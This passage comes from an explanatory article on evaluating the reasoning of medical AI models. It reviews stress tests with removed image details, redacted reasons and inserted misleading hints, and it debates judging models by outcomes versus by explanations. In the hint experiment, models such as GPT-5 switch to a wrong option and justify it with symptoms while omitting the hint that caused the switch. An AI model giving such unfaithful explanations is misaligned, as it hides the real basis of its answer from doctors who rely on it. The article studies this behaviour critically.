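A harsher test is to remove something that a sound answer depends on. In stress tests that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, models kept answering questions after researchers removed key details from the images. A careful doctor who couldn't see the relevant part of an X-ray would say so. If a model still answers correctly, it must be relying on the text, a memorised question or luck.

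Critics object that any model in a paper from June predates GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so the results can't show how current models behave. This objection applies less to what such tests reveal about the questions. If an older model can answer an image question without the important part of the image, a newer model's correct answer to that question doesn't show that it read the image.

Another version of this test removes the correct answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". Every model's accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that the models had partly been recognising familiar answers. People may also find this option harder to choose, because they have to rule out every alternative, so a fair test would compare the models'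 drop in accuracy with that of physicians.

### Did the stated reasons produce the answer?

All these tests examine how the answer relates to the evidence. They don't measure faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, and a grader can't judge that from the text alone.

To find out whether a model's stated reasons affected its answer, researchers have to ask for an answer and its reasons, change or remove one of the reasons, and ask again. If the answer changes, that reason probably mattered. Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study of this kind, in which Afolabi and colleagues tested three models from 2025 on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA.

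Afolabi and colleagues had the models give up to five reasons for each answer, and each reason had to quote the words in the question that supported it. They then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "redacted" and ran the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. They take this as a sign that the models often choose an answer first and justify it afterwards.

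But sound reasoning could produce the same result. Suppose a model diagnoses a pulmonary embolism in the breathless woman with the new knee, citing her recent operation, swollen calf and low oxygen. If the researchers hide the mention of her calf, the operation and low oxygen still point to a clot, so a good doctor would give the same answer. The swollen calf may still have contributed to the original diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one fact at a time can miss such effects, and that the redaction mark might affect a model.

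They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct and 92 right ones to spoil, and its overall accuracy fell by two points. Models are probably also less certain of answers they get wrong, which would make those answers easier to change.

The second experiment is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They added a line to each question saying that a particular option was correct, when it was actually wrong:

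| Model (2025) | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. When GPT-5 switched to the option suggested in the hint and justified it with the patient's symptoms, its explanation left out the hint, which was the most important cause of the switch. A physician grading that explanation could not know this without seeing the answer GPT-5 gave before the hint.

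A model may treat such a hint as an instruction from the user, so the result doesn't mean that models follow every misleading suggestion. With a less direct cue, where all the example questions had B as the correct answer, the models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. The researchers also counted mentions of the hint with a program that searched for certain phrases, which may have missed subtle mentions. Still, hints are common in medicine. A referral letter might include the words "probable pneumonia", and a doctor would want to know whether a model based the same diagnosis on the state of the patient's lungs or on the letter.

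Afolabi and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, MedOmni-45°, which used seven kinds of hint. It measured accuracy, resistance to misleading hints, and whether the reasoning acknowledged them. No model did well on all three measures.

In a final experiment, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the three models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The laypeople rated the models about equally, while the physicians rated GPT-5 highest on most qualities. Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians scored properties of the text, such as logical consistency, accuracy and completeness. An explanation invented after the model had reached its answer could score well on all of them.

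### Physicians also explain afterwards

The strictest reading of this evidence would rule out many good doctors too. An experienced physician may recognise shingles at a glance and list the reasons only when a student asks. According to Jiang and colleagues, studies of IDEA, the form for scoring students' notes, had already cast doubt on whether people's written reasoning reflects how they actually reason. If such a doctor's patients do well, it seems odd to demand more of a model.

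There is a good case for judging models mainly by their results. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how. An explanation can also be useful even if it is not faithful to how the model reached its answer. If a model gives true findings and a valid argument for a pulmonary embolism, the doctor can check both and order the scan, so for that one patient it matters more that the argument is sound than that it is faithful.

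The faithfulness of an explanation matters more for the next patient than for the current one. If a model's explanation cites the swollen calf but its diagnosis depended on the words "knee replacement", the model may diagnose a clot in every breathless patient with a new knee, including one who has pneumonia. A doctor who trusted the explanation would expect the model to tell the two conditions apart. Accuracy would reveal the problem only if the test included enough breathless patients with new knees and no clot, and a set of published cases may not.

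People who want to judge models by outcomes therefore need to show that the models stay accurate when the familiar pattern is misleading. They could test models on ordinary hospital patients, on cases where changing one fact changes the diagnosis, and on referrals that suggest the wrong disease. If a model did as well as physicians on all of these, and its advice led to equally good results for patients, its stated reasoning steps would matter much less.

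People who want to grade the reasoning need to show that their scores predict something the answers don't. Researchers could have physicians sort correct diagnoses by whether the explanation was sound, then change a decisive fact in each case. If the reasoning scores are useful, the models should adapt to the change more often in the cases they had explained soundly. To show that faithfulness also matters, researchers would need to find that doctors catch more of a model's mistakes when its explanations are faithful.

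Both sides also need results from physicians. Afolabi, Buckley and Rao and their colleagues did not give their tests to doctors, so there is no human figure to compare with the 10% of removals that changed an answer or the 42% of cases that GPT-5 solved from their opening words. Giving doctors the same tests would show how much of the gap between answers and reasoning is specific to language models.
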